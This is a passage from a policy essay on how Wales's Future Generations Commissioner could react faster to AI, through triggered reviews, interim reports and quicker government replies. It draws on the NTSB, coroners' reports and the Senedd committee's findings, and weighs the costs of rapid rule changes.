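The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* needed an update before it was even published, a problem that many slow bodies will recognise. The text was finished in early December 2024. Before its publication in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were far better than earlier ones, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, had to add a note about them.

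The organisers kept the large annual edition and added shorter "key updates" in between, explaining that the field moves too quickly for a single annual publication, with important changes happening within months and sometimes weeks. The first update came out in October 2025 and covered the growth in AI's abilities and what it meant for risk. Another, on safeguards, followed in November. The second full edition appeared in February 2026.

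A small team can easily write a short update on one subject while the larger group takes its time over the full report. An update is probably less reliable, because fewer people check it and the evidence is newer. It also speeds up only the advice, since governments have no more of a duty to respond to an update than to the full edition.

### What could future-generations bodies copy?

The US National Transportation Safety Board is a useful model for a body like the Welsh Commissioner's office. It can't make rules, but accidents trigger its investigations, and the Secretary of Transportation has to answer its recommendations within 90 days. On 29 January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board issued urgent recommendations six weeks later, on 11 March, and aviation officials restricted the helicopter route within days. The board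 finished the full investigation about ten months after that.

It also found that aircraft and helicopters had come dangerously close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. A review triggered by those near misses might have come before anyone died. Reviews of AI rules should also be triggered by warning signs wherever possible, especially when the harm could be irreversible.

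In Wales, a suitable trigger could be a planning application for a data centre above 100 megawatts, because applications are public, clearly dated and submitted before construction. The developments in Newport, Anglesey and Cardiff would all have met this condition, and the Commissioner could have asked for national guidance when the first large application arrived, before Microsoft started building. Developers might split projects into smaller applications to stay below the threshold, so the rule would have to count neighbouring sites together. The 2015 Welsh Act also allows one formal review to cover several public bodies, so a single review could examine how multiple councils buy AI systems.

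More frequent reports would shorten the wait in a different way. Suppose problems arise at random times, a body reports every *T* months, and the government takes *R* months to reply. The average wait between a problem and an official answer is then

*T*/2 + *R*.

With the main Welsh report every 48 months and a full reply after 11, as in 2025–26, the average wait for an answer is 35 months. A two-month deadline for the reply would reduce this to 26 months. A short report every six months would reduce it to 14, even if replies still took 11 months, and both changes together would reduce it to five. An answer may be a refusal, and the calculation ignores the time it takes to write a report. But it suggests that if the office could have only one of these changes, it should choose the interim reports.

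### What the Senedd committee proposed

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, which scrutinises the Commissioner, gathered evidence from May to December 2025 and published its findings in *Fit for the Future?* (2026). The committee found that progress under the Act was mixed and that lasting change across the public sector was "proving to be elusive". None of its eight recommendations mentions AI, but several affect how fast the Commissioner could act on it.

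One problem is money. Formal reviews cost extra, and Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that he can no longer hold reserves for them because accounting rules have changed. The committee called this unacceptable and asked ministers for a solution before the election. In the longer term, it wants the next government to consider letting the Senedd appoint and fund the Commissioner, which would also make it harder for ministers to punish an unwelcome review. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office guides a public sector of almost £30 billion on £1.6 million a year, about £1 for every £19,000.

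The committee also wants a short bill that would let ministers change statutory deadlines across a set of Acts without passing a new Act each time. The bill is meant to align the many reporting cycles, but ministers could presumably also use it to shorten one. The committee also wants the government to consider letting the Commissioner challenge decisions in court. The Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* describes this as part of giving the Act "real teeth". Sophie Howe, the previous Commissioner, asked for a narrower power to follow up formal reviews and go to court if a public body fails to comply with one. She said that even the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get action.

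Neither of them asked for a deadline measured in weeks, but Wales already has one for replies to coroners' reports. When a coroner in England or Wales reports a danger that could cause more deaths, the organisation responsible has 56 days to reply. Many reply late or not at all, and the coroner can't make them act, so a deadline needs someone to publicise late or missing replies.

| Change | Where the idea comes from | What it would take |
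|---|---|---|
| Reviews that start when a stated event occurs | An inference from accident investigation | A published list of triggers; no new law |
| Short interim reports on AI | An inference from the *International AI Safety Report* | Staff time; no new law |
| Reserves for formal reviews | The Senedd committee | New accounting arrangements |
| Reserves for other urgent work | An inference from the committee's proposal | The same, with a wider purpose |
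| A reply from government within weeks | An inference from coroners' reports and accident investigation | An amendment to the Act, or a voluntary promise by ministers |
| Power to change statutory deadlines | The Senedd committee | A short bill |
| Power to go to court | The Senedd committee and, in a narrower form, Howe | An amendment to the Act |

The changes that need legislation will be slow. The committee asked for a review of the Act, with draft findings by June 2027, and for new legislation before the 2030 election. A law that helps the Commissioner act faster might therefore arrive five years after the inquiry began. The Commissioner could publish triggers and interim reports much sooner, because the Act sets a latest date for the main report and doesn't forbid shorter ones. Walker told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee (2026) in February that he would review his strategy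 at its halfway point, around the end of the year. He could introduce the triggers and interim reports then, if he is willing to move staff from other work.

### What faster rules cost

Frequent rule changes put companies that prepare early at a disadvantage. Those that hired specialists to meet the AI Act's August 2026 deadline spent money that companies betting on a delay saved. Next time, more companies will bet on a delay, fewer will be ready, and lawmakers will have another reason to postpone. Frequently changing what a government measures has drawbacks too. Walker opposes a rolling review of the 50 national indicators because it would "keep moving the goalposts" and make progress impossible to assess, and the committee agreed with him.

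Reporting can also be too frequent. Welsh public services boards have to write a well-being assessment and a plan every five years. The Vale of Glamorgan Council said the preparation takes nearly half of each cycle, and Denbighshire said little changes between assessments. Repeating the whole exercise every year would leave the boards no time for anything else. Interim reports are worthwhile only if they are short and cover subjects that have changed.

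Industry may benefit most from frequent revision of the rules. Carvão and colleagues discuss the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation tends to serve the firms it covers, because each firm has a lot at stake while the public's interest is spread thinly over many people. This can happen without corruption, since companies know more than the regulator, hire its staff and influence which questions it considers. Every revision gives them another chance to shape the rules, and a large developer can send experts to every consultation, while a small charity may manage one. People not yet born can't attend any, so a future-generations body could do useful work just by attending every one.

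Triggers also produce false alarms. Suppose that 2% of new models have some dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 90% of the time but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless models. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 harmless ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. That would make an automatic ban hard to defend, but a two-week outside examination would be much easier to defend because it could clear most of the harmless models with little delay. Regulators can also misjudge events. Carvão and colleagues mention Cass Sunstein's point that regulators have the same biases as everyone else, so they may overreact to a vivid incident and neglect a larger but less dramatic risk.

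The last drawback is that fewer people debate a change to a deadline or a threshold in public when ministers can make it on their own. This is presumably why the committee wants its bill to be "narrowly-drawn". Politicians may also turn against a body that interrupts them too often, as Israel's politicians did.

Lawmakers can limit this loss by taking their time over the trigger and the response, and making only the final step quick. Governments negotiated for years before agreeing on the Montreal Protocol, and in those negotiations they decided who could tighten it and how. This let them bring the end of CFCs forward by four years at a single meeting in 1992.
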